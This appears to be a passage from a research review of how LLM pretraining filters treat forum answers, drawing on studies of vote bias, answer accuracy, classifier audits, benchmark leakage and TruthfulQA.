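In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) took much less from the forum to build OpenMathReasoning, the dataset behind the winning entry in a competition for mathematical AI. A language model extracted 580,000 problems from 620,000 discussions. Removing multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions and invalid problems left 550,000, and removing those too close to known benchmarks left 540,000. The team discarded the users' written solutions but kept the final answers where possible.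 Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote up to 32 new solutions for each problem.

Moshkov and colleagues then used the forum's answer to check the model's solutions, discarding any that ended in a different answer. The refinement methods, by contrast, use a model to clean up what forum users wrote.

This arrangement often limits the harm from wrong forum answers. Suppose the forum's answer to the falling-ball problem is 4 seconds. Nearly all the models' solutions will reach the correct answer, 2 seconds, and fail the test, so the problem adds little or nothing to the training data and doesn't teach the model that the ball takes 4 seconds. The harm is greater when the models sometimes make the same mistake as the forum, because the filter then keeps the solutions with that mistake and discards the correct ones.

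However, only 190,000 of the 540,000 problems have an answer from the forum. Another 260,000 began as proofs, which a model converted into questions with a definite answer, and for the last 90,000 the model found no answer in the discussion. For these 350,000 problems, about 65% of the dataset, Moshkov and colleagues treated the most common answer among the models' solutions as correct.

Majority voting works well when mistakes are scattered. Suppose 12 of 32 solutions reach the right answer. If the other 20 are spread over ten wrong answers, the right one wins comfortably. But if 15 of them make the same mistake, their wrong answer wins 15 to 12 and becomes the reference answer. Majority votes among models therefore fail in the same way as those among Reddit users, when many voters make the same mistake.

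Across all the problems, the filter cut 5.2 million solutions to 3.2 million. It checks only the final answer, so it keeps solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

### What closed developers disclose

The developers of these methods chose to publish them, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots have disclosed far less. In 2024, the Allen Institute wrote in *Dolma* that the documents for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude gave little or no information about the pretraining data, not even its size or where it came from. Readers can't learn from such documents whether a developer drops low-scoring answers, separates replies from their threads, or has a model rewrite them.

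Even developers that release their models for anyone to download often don't disclose how they handle this kind of text. Meta explained how it ordered Stack Exchange answers for the first LLaMA, but it described the training data for Llama 2, released later the same year, only vaguely.

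## How often are highly voted answers wrong?

Filtering answers by votes relies on popular answers being more likely to be right. They are if voters can recognise a correct answer and vote for it. But voters also respond to style, and they can only vote on what they see, which favours answers posted early or shown near the top of the page. Existing votes may also sway them. The score combines all these influences, so a filter that requires a score of 3 will keep some posts that got their votes only for being funny or early.

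### One early vote can change the final score

Good comments attract votes both early and late, so ordinary data can't show whether the early votes caused the later ones. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) addressed this with an experiment on a news site where users rate comments. The researchers randomly gave some comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison. According to MIT News, the site works much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

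After a false upvote, the next person to view the comment was 32% more likely to upvote it. The comment was also 30% more likely to reach a very high score, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A false downvote attracted further downvotes, but it also led other users to upvote the comment to compensate, and the two effects cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that high ratings don't necessarily imply high quality, but the experiment didn't measure accuracy. According to Aral's own account, *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review), users voted on how much they enjoyed a comment. A 25% boost from one vote is also fairly modest, though larger swings are possible in theory. In a mathematical model by Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, the same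 item can settle at quite different ratings depending on which ratings came first.

Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. They sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, cast a random upvote or downvote on about two thirds of them, and checked the scores four days later. One upvote raised the average post's final score by 11% but made no clear difference to the average comment's score. One downvote cut the average comment's score by 37%.

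Downvotes likely did more damage on Reddit because they made comments less visible. Glenski and Weninger point out that the site in the earlier experiment listed comments by recency. Reddit ranks them by votes and shows only the top 200 by default, so a comment that drops in the ranking loses readers who might have upvoted it. If the person who made a mistake is the first to read a correction and downvotes it out of annoyance, that one vote could bury the correction.

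A random vote on a comment also had less effect when it came half an hour or an hour after the comment. Most comments in the sample never received any votes, so a threshold of 3, like the one in *Dolma*, would mostly remove comments that nobody had voted on rather than comments that readers disliked.

### Which traits earn votes

Voters partly reward writers for sounding like members of the community. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, measured how closely discussion threads in eight subreddits matched their community's usual style. Their best style model kept a vocabulary of fewer than 900 words and replaced every other word with its part of speech, so it captured phrasing and jargon more than subject matter.

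Threads closer to the house style tended to score higher in all eight subreddits. The rank correlation (0 means no relation, 1 means identical rankings) ranged from 0.13 in r/fitness to 0.53 in r/politics, with 0.32 in r/askscience. Threads closer to the community's usual topics didn't tend to score higher, and in four subreddits they scored significantly lower. These are only correlations, and experienced members may both know the house style and have better things to say.

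In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) studied 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, all in the top 5% of their subreddit by score. Half the comments were from 2016 and half from 2022. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list up to three traits that explained each comment's popularity. It labelled 48% of the comments relatable and 42% humorous. Humour appeared in every subreddit in 2016, and in every one except r/legaladvice in 2022.

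Accuracy was much less widespread, reaching the middle band (traits found in 20 to 60 of the subreddits) only in 2022. Conciseness was among the most widespread traits in 2016, which fits badly with *Dolma*'s 500-character minimum for comments. Higher values on a combined measure of supportive, agreeable and polite language went with lower scores in more than three quarters of the subreddits that showed a clear relationship.

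The trait counts are limited evidence for several reasons. In a sample of comments, human annotators confirmed 77% of the traits GPT-4o named. GPT-4o named traits only for popular comments, so humour may be just as common in unpopular ones. It was also explaining popularity rather than checking facts, and many of the 80 subreddits are for jokes, games or sport, where accuracy rarely comes up.

It's plausible that voters reward confidence, but none of these studies tests whether confident wording earns votes when accuracy is held fixed. Researchers could test this directly by writing right and wrong answers with and without "I think" and showing each voter one version of each answer at random. Confidence isn't among the widespread traits in Goyal and colleagues' lists, but that may only be because GPT-4o didn't name it.

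### Code that runs but isn't secure

To measure how often popular answers are wrong, someone other than the voters has to check them. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports such a check of 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code, posted between 2008 and 2017. The researchers labelled the code by hand against a list of known weaknesses, such as broken encryption methods and keys that are too short.

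They judged 644 of the answers, or 45%, to be insecure. Of the 536 answers that askers had accepted, 239 were insecure, which is also 45%. Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones (14 against 5), but a rank-based test showed no significant difference (p = 0.97), so a few very popular answers probably explain the gap in the averages. On this evidence, an answer's score doesn't indicate whether it is secure.

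The author's reputation was slightly more informative. Of 208 answers by the site's most trusted users (those with at least 20,000 reputation points), 34% were insecure, compared with 47% of other answers.

The worst subject was SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic and verify a server's identity, where 70% of answers were insecure. A typical insecure answer fixes a connection error by making the program accept any server's certificate. This removes the error, so people with the same problem upvote the answer, but the program can no longer detect an impostor. Voters can easily see whether code runs, but running it usually doesn't reveal a security hole. Fischer and colleagues give the convenience of such fixes as one reason for their high scores.

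The 45% figure doesn't apply to Stack Overflow as a whole, because Fischer and colleagues sampled code that appeared in more than one place, and these answers tended to have more views than others. Some of the insecure answers also predate the discovery of the weakness. For example, several recommended MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints, before researchers showed in practice how badly it was broken, and such answers kept their votes after they went out of date.

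Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found 52,177 answers with a comment containing a word such as "obsolete" or "deprecated". They checked a sample by hand, and about 75% of those answers were out of date. In 58% of cases the comment came within a day of the answer, which suggests that most of the answers were already out of date when they were posted. The asker had accepted 44% of them.

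The study doesn't give an error rate, because its sample includes only outdated answers that commenters flagged. For node.js, the tag with the highest rate, commenters had flagged 0.36% of answers as outdated. In the hand-checked sample, 64% of the outdated answers still worked for people with older software. The study also counts comments rather than votes, so it can't show whether highly voted answers are less likely to be outdated.

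### Medical advice on Reddit

In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists reviewed 300 Reddit posts in which people shared a photograph of a skin problem and asked what it was. For each post, they gave their own diagnoses and graded the most upvoted comment that offered one. In 31% of cases, that comment named a condition that none of the three had suggested. On five-point scales, the graded comments averaged 3.28 for accuracy and 2.33 for being misleading or dangerous.

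The 31% shouldn't be read as an error rate, because all three dermatologists agreed with one another on only 52% of the posts, probably because a patient's photograph and a few lines of history give little information for a diagnosis. They could also see the Reddit comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The study graded only the top comment, so we can't tell whether it was better than the ones below it.

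*Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016), a smaller study, found better advice. Seventeen people, eight of them doctors, rated 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox on Reddit and two British forums, Mumsnet and Patient. Of 78 complete ratings, 63 fell in the best two of four bands and only three in the worst. Ratings differed greatly by subject, with chickenpox accounting for 17 of the 20 lowest.

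The raters judged whole threads, including any replies that corrected earlier ones, so a good rating doesn't mean the top reply was right. Laypeople and doctors sometimes rated the same thread quite differently. For a Reddit thread about whether a rash was chickenpox, four doctors gave total scores of 13 to 23 and three laypeople gave 10 to 15, where 25 is the worst possible. On a thread about the chickenpox vaccine, though, the laypeople were harsher on average than the doctors.

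### Where crowds correct themselves

Votes can improve what people read. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) randomly ordered comments on large public Facebook pages either by recency or by feedback from other users. With feedback ordering, people saw better comments and wrote better replies. This is experimental evidence that crowd feedback carries useful information, although the study measured the quality of discussion, not the correctness of answers. The herding that Muchnik and colleagues found appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or IT.

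Stack Overflow readers often explain in comments what is wrong with an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 79% of the comments calling an answer outdated gave some evidence, and in 45% of cases the comments supplied a newer solution. But users updated only 20.5% of the outdated answers and added a new answer in 6.3% of cases, taking 118 days on average to do either. Zhang and colleagues found no asker who then moved the acceptance mark to a different answer. A pipeline that drops the comments therefore loses the corrections in them.

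Late corrections also have less time to gather votes. Fischer and colleagues describe a question about encrypting text in Java, where the accepted answer from 2011 recommended DES, an insecure method. Users pointed out the problem in several comments, and somebody posted a secure answer in 2013, when the first had already had two years to gather votes.

Some evidence suggests that voters appreciate warnings. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) looked at insecure answers whose code had ended up in Android apps, and found that those with a security warning scored significantly higher than those without. However, popular answers have more readers who might point out a flaw, so the high score may have come before the warning. Either way, the insecure code is still on the page with a high score.

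Votes are probably most reliable where readers can check an answer. Someone who knows the formula can work out in a minute that a ball takes 2 seconds to fall 20 metres, and a programmer can run code. Hidden flaws are harder to catch, and so are claims that take expert knowledge to judge. Answer quality can also vary widely by topic within one field. In Fischer and colleagues' sample, 94% of the answers on public-key encryption were secure, compared with 30% of those on SSL/TLS.

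### Fewer questions since ChatGPT

Most of these studies describe forums as they were before chatbots, and Stack Overflow has since shrunk. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* puts the peak at about 200,000 new questions a month around 2014. The decline began before ChatGPT and accelerated after its launch in November 2022. Slashdot's latest figure of about 300 a month probably covers only the first few days of January 2026. A blog post, *Stack Overflow Questions Hit Near-Zero (3,862 in December)*, gives a more believable count for December 2025, which is still 98% below the peak.

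The mix of questions has changed too. Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Within seven months, questions that combined areas of expertise in new ways made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. People seem to take routine questions to a chatbot and unusual ones to the forum. That could make new threads more valuable as training data, but unusual questions have fewer readers who can spot a wrong answer.

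The people who answer may also be changing. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, covers a University of Auckland study led by Kenny Ching, who argues that experts have less reason to contribute when readers can't easily tell their answers from AI-written ones. The blog post with the December count offers one example. Its author used to write two or three Stack Overflow answers a week but now writes none, and reports that AI-powered bots often answer new questions immediately.

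Neither account measures whether the answers have become less accurate. Vote scores couldn't show this either, because they tracked security poorly even when the site was busy. Finding out would require a check like Fischer and colleagues' on answers from before and after ChatGPT's launch.

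## What do audits show the filters prefer and discard?

Researchers audit a filter by running it on pages with known properties and checking which ones score well. They have done this for writing style, length, topic and page format, and for the people who write the pages or appear in them. Scores vary strongly with most of these properties. No published audit seems to have tested whether a filter scores true pages higher than false ones.

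### Tidier writing scores higher

A good way to test a filter for style bias is to change a page's style but keep its facts. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

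| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly pass a cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that scored 2 or less before the rewrite. (The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the paper's abstract but 6% in the body.) A few percent matters because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

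Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu classifier score in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined. A chatty review of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, and a blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from -0.04 to 1.79. The score of a page with a classroom activity on binary code, which already looked like teaching material, barely changed (4.17 to 4.15).

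In the original tea review, the reviewer wrote "I think" before guessing why the last sips were sweeter. Qwen's rewrite stated the guess as fact and scored over two points higher. This one example can't show that hedging itself lowers the score, because the rest of the style changed too. Deleting the hedges from a few thousand pages, changing nothing else, and rescoring them would show whether it does.

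Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked whether the fault came from the small classifier or from the grades it learned from. Three master's students graded each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, and their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests the large model's grades were already too high. However, the researchers had picked the pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller. They also acknowledge that automatic rewriting must have introduced some inaccuracies, so all these figures are approximate.

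Some evidence suggests that the classifier does not prefer Wikipedia as such. *It's All Training* (2026) reports FineWeb-Edu scores for 100 English documents from each of six corpora. A synthetic corpus, SYNTH, had the highest average (2.23), and FineWiki, which comes from Wikipedia, did not score well. But FineWiki's scores may reflect subject rather than style, because Wikipedia has many articles on villages and football clubs, which are of little use in a primary school. The rewriting experiment is a better test of style because it holds the subject fixed. The classifier may give high scores to tidy, impersonal prose in general.

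Classifier developers know about this risk. When Li and colleagues tried Wikipedia as a reference set for DCLM, they first deleted the section titles "See Also" and "References". At least one of these titles appears in 90% of articles, so the classifier could have learned to rely on them instead of the rest of the text.

It is often hard to tell what a classifier has learned. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic text and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. The Nordic classifier may have learned something about content that carries over between languages, or it may have learned the formatting that the good examples share in every language, such as the layout of instructions and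 replies. Turki and colleagues say they can't determine which.

### Filtered text drifts away from the reference set

As the first section described, Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering raises benchmark scores but often makes a model worse at predicting the reference texts. The density ratio $r=p_{HQ}/p_{LQ}$ explains why. The filter keeps web pages whose ratio is at least some cutoff $\tau$. The kept text has the web's density, $p_{LQ}$, wherever $r\geq\tau$, and zero elsewhere. Since $p_{LQ}=p_{HQ}/r$, its density is

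$$p_{\text{kept}}(x)=w(x)\,p_{HQ}(x),\qquad w(x)\propto\begin{cases}1/r(x) & \text{if } r(x)\geq\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The kept text is a reweighted version of the reference set. Suppose the cutoff is 2. Reference texts with a ratio of 1, which are as common on the web as in the reference set, get no weight. Those with a ratio of 2 get a weight of 1/2, and those with a ratio of 8 get 1/8. A model trained on the kept text is therefore not trained on the kinds of reference text that read like the ordinary web, and it gets little training on the kinds least like it.

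Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, models became steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The high-scoring groups were also the closest to the grade-school science questions in the ARC-Easy benchmark, which helps explain why benchmark scores rose anyway.

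A filter can select data that trains a better model than its own reference examples do. The researchers used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, to select the top 20% of a web corpus. That 20% became a new reference set, large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. When they filtered the web again using the new reference set and kept the top 1%, the resulting model reached 53.8%.

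The classifiers also learn unintended preferences. Texts in OpenOrca are shorter than those in the web corpus, so the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. Adjusting the lengths in OpenOrca didn't remove this bias until the researchers also used shorter web pages as negative examples. A classifier based on KnowledgePile didn't have the bias.

Nait Saada and colleagues then proposed a test of whether a score measures quality at all. Training on clean text should make a model better at predicting even dirty text than training on the dirty text does, because clean text is easier to learn from. They first tried this on artificial data, in which they shuffled the words of some documents. Models trained on data with fewer shuffled documents were mostly better at predicting the more heavily shuffled data, as expected. (The exception was training on data with no shuffling at all.)

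Nait Saada and colleagues then sorted web pages into bands by classifier score, and the pattern disappeared. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than a model trained on the top 5% itself. The researchers suggest that the pages in the middle bands may be more diverse.

This test is demanding, and a filter that fails it can still be useful. It measures how well a model predicts text, not whether the text is accurate, so a large collection of well-written falsehoods might pass.

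### Exam questions rise to the top

Choosing a filter by benchmark scores goes wrong if the filter also lets in more pages that contain the benchmark questions.

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 pages from FineWeb. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school word problems) and ten from GPQA (very hard science questions). Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers: DCLM's, FineWeb-Edu's, one used for the first OLMo model's training data, and their own.

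DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked the benchmark items highly, though less consistently, and the GAPERON classifier didn't noticeably favour them. Godey and colleagues, who built the GAPERON classifier, attribute the difference to training. DCLM's training examples resemble short questions with worked answers, and FineWeb-Edu's prompt was written to favour school material. The GAPERON classifier was trained on grades for general quality, including clarity, coherence and grammar.

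If a filter keeps only the top 5% of text in a crawl, and that 5% includes a page with leaked MMLU questions, the page's share of the training data becomes 20 times as large. At DCLM's usual cutoff of 10%, it becomes 10 times as large.

Godey and colleagues found an educational website in the DCLM dataset that contained a substantial part of the MMLU benchmark's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. They also searched the training data of two generations of OLMo models for exact copies of MMLU questions. They found 1% of the questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second generation's data, which used DCLM's filter. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole increase, and some matches are too generic to indicate a copy of MMLU, such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

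OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest of MMLU. Two models from outside the OLMo family had larger gaps, 8.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.4 for EuroLLM-9B, so the gap alone doesn't show that OLMo-2-7B memorised the questions. The matched questions may be easier, or they may be in all three models' training data.

Leakage probably explains only a small part of the gains from filtering. When Godey and colleagues deliberately trained on benchmark test sets, even a mixture with 75% test data put their models only moderately ahead of other open ones. A few leaked pages among trillions of tokens should have a much smaller effect. In a small trial that didn't include MMLU or GSM8K, data selected by the GAPERON classifier did about as well as FineWeb-Edu, so a filter can raise some benchmark scores without favouring exam questions. The full-size GAPERON models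 lagged on benchmarks, but their developers list several possible reasons besides the filter.

A more important explanation is that the filters change the topics and formats of the training text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. They measured the mixture that each filter selects, then built a second dataset with the same mixture but with pages chosen at random within each category.

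A model with about 1.4 billion parameters averaged 51.6% on nine tests when trained on unselected text and 54.2% when trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection. Copying only FineWeb-Edu's mix of page categories gave 53.8%, or 84% of the gain. So most of the filter's benefit here came from favoring certain kinds of page rather than from picking better pages of each kind. For DCLM's filter, copying the mix gave only 35% of the gain. DCLM's filter must be selecting for something else within each category, but the experiment doesn't show what. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories don't capture spelling mistakes or factual errors.

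All this makes it hard to conclude from a higher MMLU or GSM8K score that a filter improved a model's reasoning. The score could also rise because the model saw more science or became more used to the format of short questions and worked answers. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the model on new questions in an unfamiliar format, ideally on subjects the filter doesn't favour.

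### DCLM keeps forum text and FineWeb-Edu drops it

Wettig and colleagues' categories also show how each filter changes the share of crowd answers. The numbers below are percentages of the text before and after filtering, with each filter keeping about 15% of the text.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
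| FAQ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Crowd discussion (the first two rows combined) makes up 9.1% of the text before filtering, 5.6% of FineWeb-Edu's selection and 15% of DCLM's. DCLM keeps nearly half of all text from question-and-answer forums and about 22% of text from comment sections and discussion forums, while FineWeb-Edu keeps about 22% and 8% respectively. A developer who switches from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM therefore nearly triples the share of crowd discussion in the selected web text, perhaps without intending to.

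DCLM's filter presumably favours this material because of its reference set. Li and colleagues used a thread from r/ExplainLikeImFive only if the question had a score of at least 0, the best comment had a score of at least 5, and there were at least three comments. The filter therefore favours pages that sound like upvoted Reddit explanations, even on sites that have no voting, and popularity is only loosely related to accuracy, as the previous section described.

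Keeping more forum text isn't necessarily bad, since forums contain many good answers and DCLM may well pick the better ones. The audit counts formats and doesn't assess the quality of the answers. Its format labels are also imperfect. They come from a small model trained to copy Llama 3.1 405B, and the two agree about 92% of the time when the larger model is confident. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because language models had trouble telling them apart.

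Classifiers can also miss corrections. FineWeb-Edu's classifier can read at most 512 tokens at a time, about 400 words, and the GAPERON pipeline cuts every page to that length before scoring it. If a forum thread opens with a long question and a confident wrong answer, the reply that points out the mistake may come too late to affect the score.

### Whose pages get dropped

The earlier audits mostly examined whose writing the filters remove. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) studied high school newspapers and found that GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to accept text from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas, according to *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024).

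*AboutMe* extended the question to 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator. Lucy and colleagues extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations, then ran six quality filters and four language detectors on another page from each site. For most filters, they considered both keeping only the top 10% of pages and removing only the bottom 10%.

A page's topic strongly affected its score. A classifier like GPT-3's put 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites in its top 10%, and 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites in its bottom 10%. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. These scores don't look like a good way to find reliable information, since a home inspector probably knows more about damp walls than a news correspondent does.

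The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for editing, but organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. Every classifier in the study scored longer pages higher, the opposite of the bias that Nait Saada and colleagues found with OpenOrca. Whether a filter favours long or short pages seems to depend on the examples its developers used.

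Language detection is also biased. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detector misclassified as foreign words. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

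Other audits examine the people a page mentions. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a 2021 study of the C4 corpus by Dodge and colleagues found that its filtering was associated with a reduction in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Stranisci and Hardmeier themselves ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people.

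C4's list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Most of the other filters for harmful content also removed more mentions of women. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men, and they removed far more text. A classifier based on WebText, the pages linked from Reddit, removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but their numbers support that only for the harmful-content filters.

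Many of these results concern older filters and may not carry over to DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. But they show that a filter can sort pages by occupation or place even when nobody designed it to.

### Nobody has compared true and false versions of a page

A few recent filters do include accuracy in their criteria. Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality, using a prompt with six criteria, one of which included "factual reliability". But the model gave each page a single label for all six, so a clear, detailed and well-organised page could be rated well despite an error.

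Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, went further and gave accuracy its own score. They showed GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, pairs of excerpts from educational web pages and asked which was more accurate. A smaller model then learned to give each page a score $s$, so that the probability of GPT-4.1-mini preferring page $j$ to page $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-s_i)}}.$$

If one page scores a point higher than the other, the predicted chance that GPT-4.1-mini picks it is 73%. The smaller model picked the same page as GPT-4.1-mini in over 86% of new pairs on every criterion, and in 91.7% on average.

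The smaller model agrees closely with GPT-4.1-mini, but nobody checked GPT-4.1-mini's judgments against the facts. If GPT-4.1-mini treats a misconception as true, the smaller model will learn to give high scores to pages that repeat it. The pairs were also random, so the pages differed in subject, style and level as well as accuracy. A model can prefer an encyclopedia entry to a sales pitch without checking the facts in either.

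When Garrod and colleagues scored a separate collection of teaching materials, the accuracy scores for preschool materials fell into two clusters. They suggest that one cluster may be fairy tales and other fantasy. Recognizing fantasy is useful, but it is a very different task from noticing that a calculation omits a square root.

They also found that, among pages that had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, none of the six new scores, including the one for accuracy, had a correlation above 0.33 with FineWeb-Edu's own score. This suggests that even if the accuracy score is a good one, FineWeb-Edu's score is a poor substitute for it, at least among the pages the filter keeps.

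Other new pipelines do not score accuracy. The model-based filter in *CuraWeb* (2026) scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any document that falls short on even one. This cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

The missing audit would reverse Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment by holding the style fixed and changing the facts. Researchers could take pages with a checkable claim, write a false version of each with the same length and tone, and score both. If a filter's scores don't depend on truth, the true version would score higher about half the time. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The first section's arithmetic, which uses made-up weights, suggests that changing one number would barely change the score from DCLM's classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier works differently and could do better.

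The false versions should include common misconceptions as well as easily planted random errors, such as "The ball lands after 4 seconds." Misconceptions are more worrying because the filter's reference set may contain them too.

Matched pairs wouldn't fully show how a filter affects accuracy on the real web, where truth and style are somewhat correlated. People who write carefully probably also check their facts more often, so a filter that measures only style might still remove more false pages than true ones. To find out, researchers would have to fact-check random samples of the pages that a filter keeps and drops, comparing pages on the same subject. This would take much more work than scoring pairs, but a few hundred pages on medicine or computer security would be a good start.

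## What does a model learn from right and wrong answers to the same question?

Web filters don't check facts, so the training text contains both right and wrong answers to the same question, and a model has to divide its probability between them. The split seems to depend largely on how common each answer is and on whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

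Language models give false answers for at least two reasons. When GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 (the answer is 152,643), it hadn't learned to multiply well enough, and a better model would get it right. But GPT-3 also answered that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck. Many people have written this, so a model that predicts web text well should assign it a high probability. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. A model that learns the same text better should give more such answers.

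TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat human falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The early questions were tried on the largest GPT-3 model, and the ones it consistently got right were dropped, which left 437. The other 380 were written afterwards and not tested. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "No comment" every time. TruthfulQA therefore also measures whether each answer is informative.

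The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. This is partly because smaller models give vaguer answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where vagueness is no advantage.

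Lin and colleagues had kept many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so they checked whether the questions exploited some quirk of GPT-3 rather than its training text. When they changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size, although the team had not used them to choose the questions. This evidence is fairly convincing but indirect, because they inferred what was common in the training text from what the models wrote.

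### Where TruthfulQA stands now

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested later models, of up to 540 billion parameters, on ten tasks where larger models had seemed to do worse. On average, scores fell at first as models got larger, then rose again.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) finds a similar turning point for TruthfulQA. Below a certain size, models that score higher on HellaSwag score lower on TruthfulQA, and above it the two scores rise together. That size varies from about 0.12 billion parameters for Meta's OPT models to 7 billion for the Falcon family. Phi and Gemma, two families with more curated training data, showed no trade-off at any size tested. That fits the idea that careful data selection makes models more truthful, but these families differ from the others in many ways besides their data.

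*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that even base models now seem to improve with size. Chat models also score well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for a good part of the progress.

The post introduced a version of the test with one true and one false answer per question. In *KatotohananQA*, Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) report scores on this version of 97.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97.7% for GPT-5 and 97.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. They also translated the questions into Filipino. GPT-5's score didn't change, but DeepSeek V3's fell from 84.7% to 57.2%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A model that rejects a myth in English may therefore fail to reject it in another language, although some of the drop may reflect the model's weaker Filipino.

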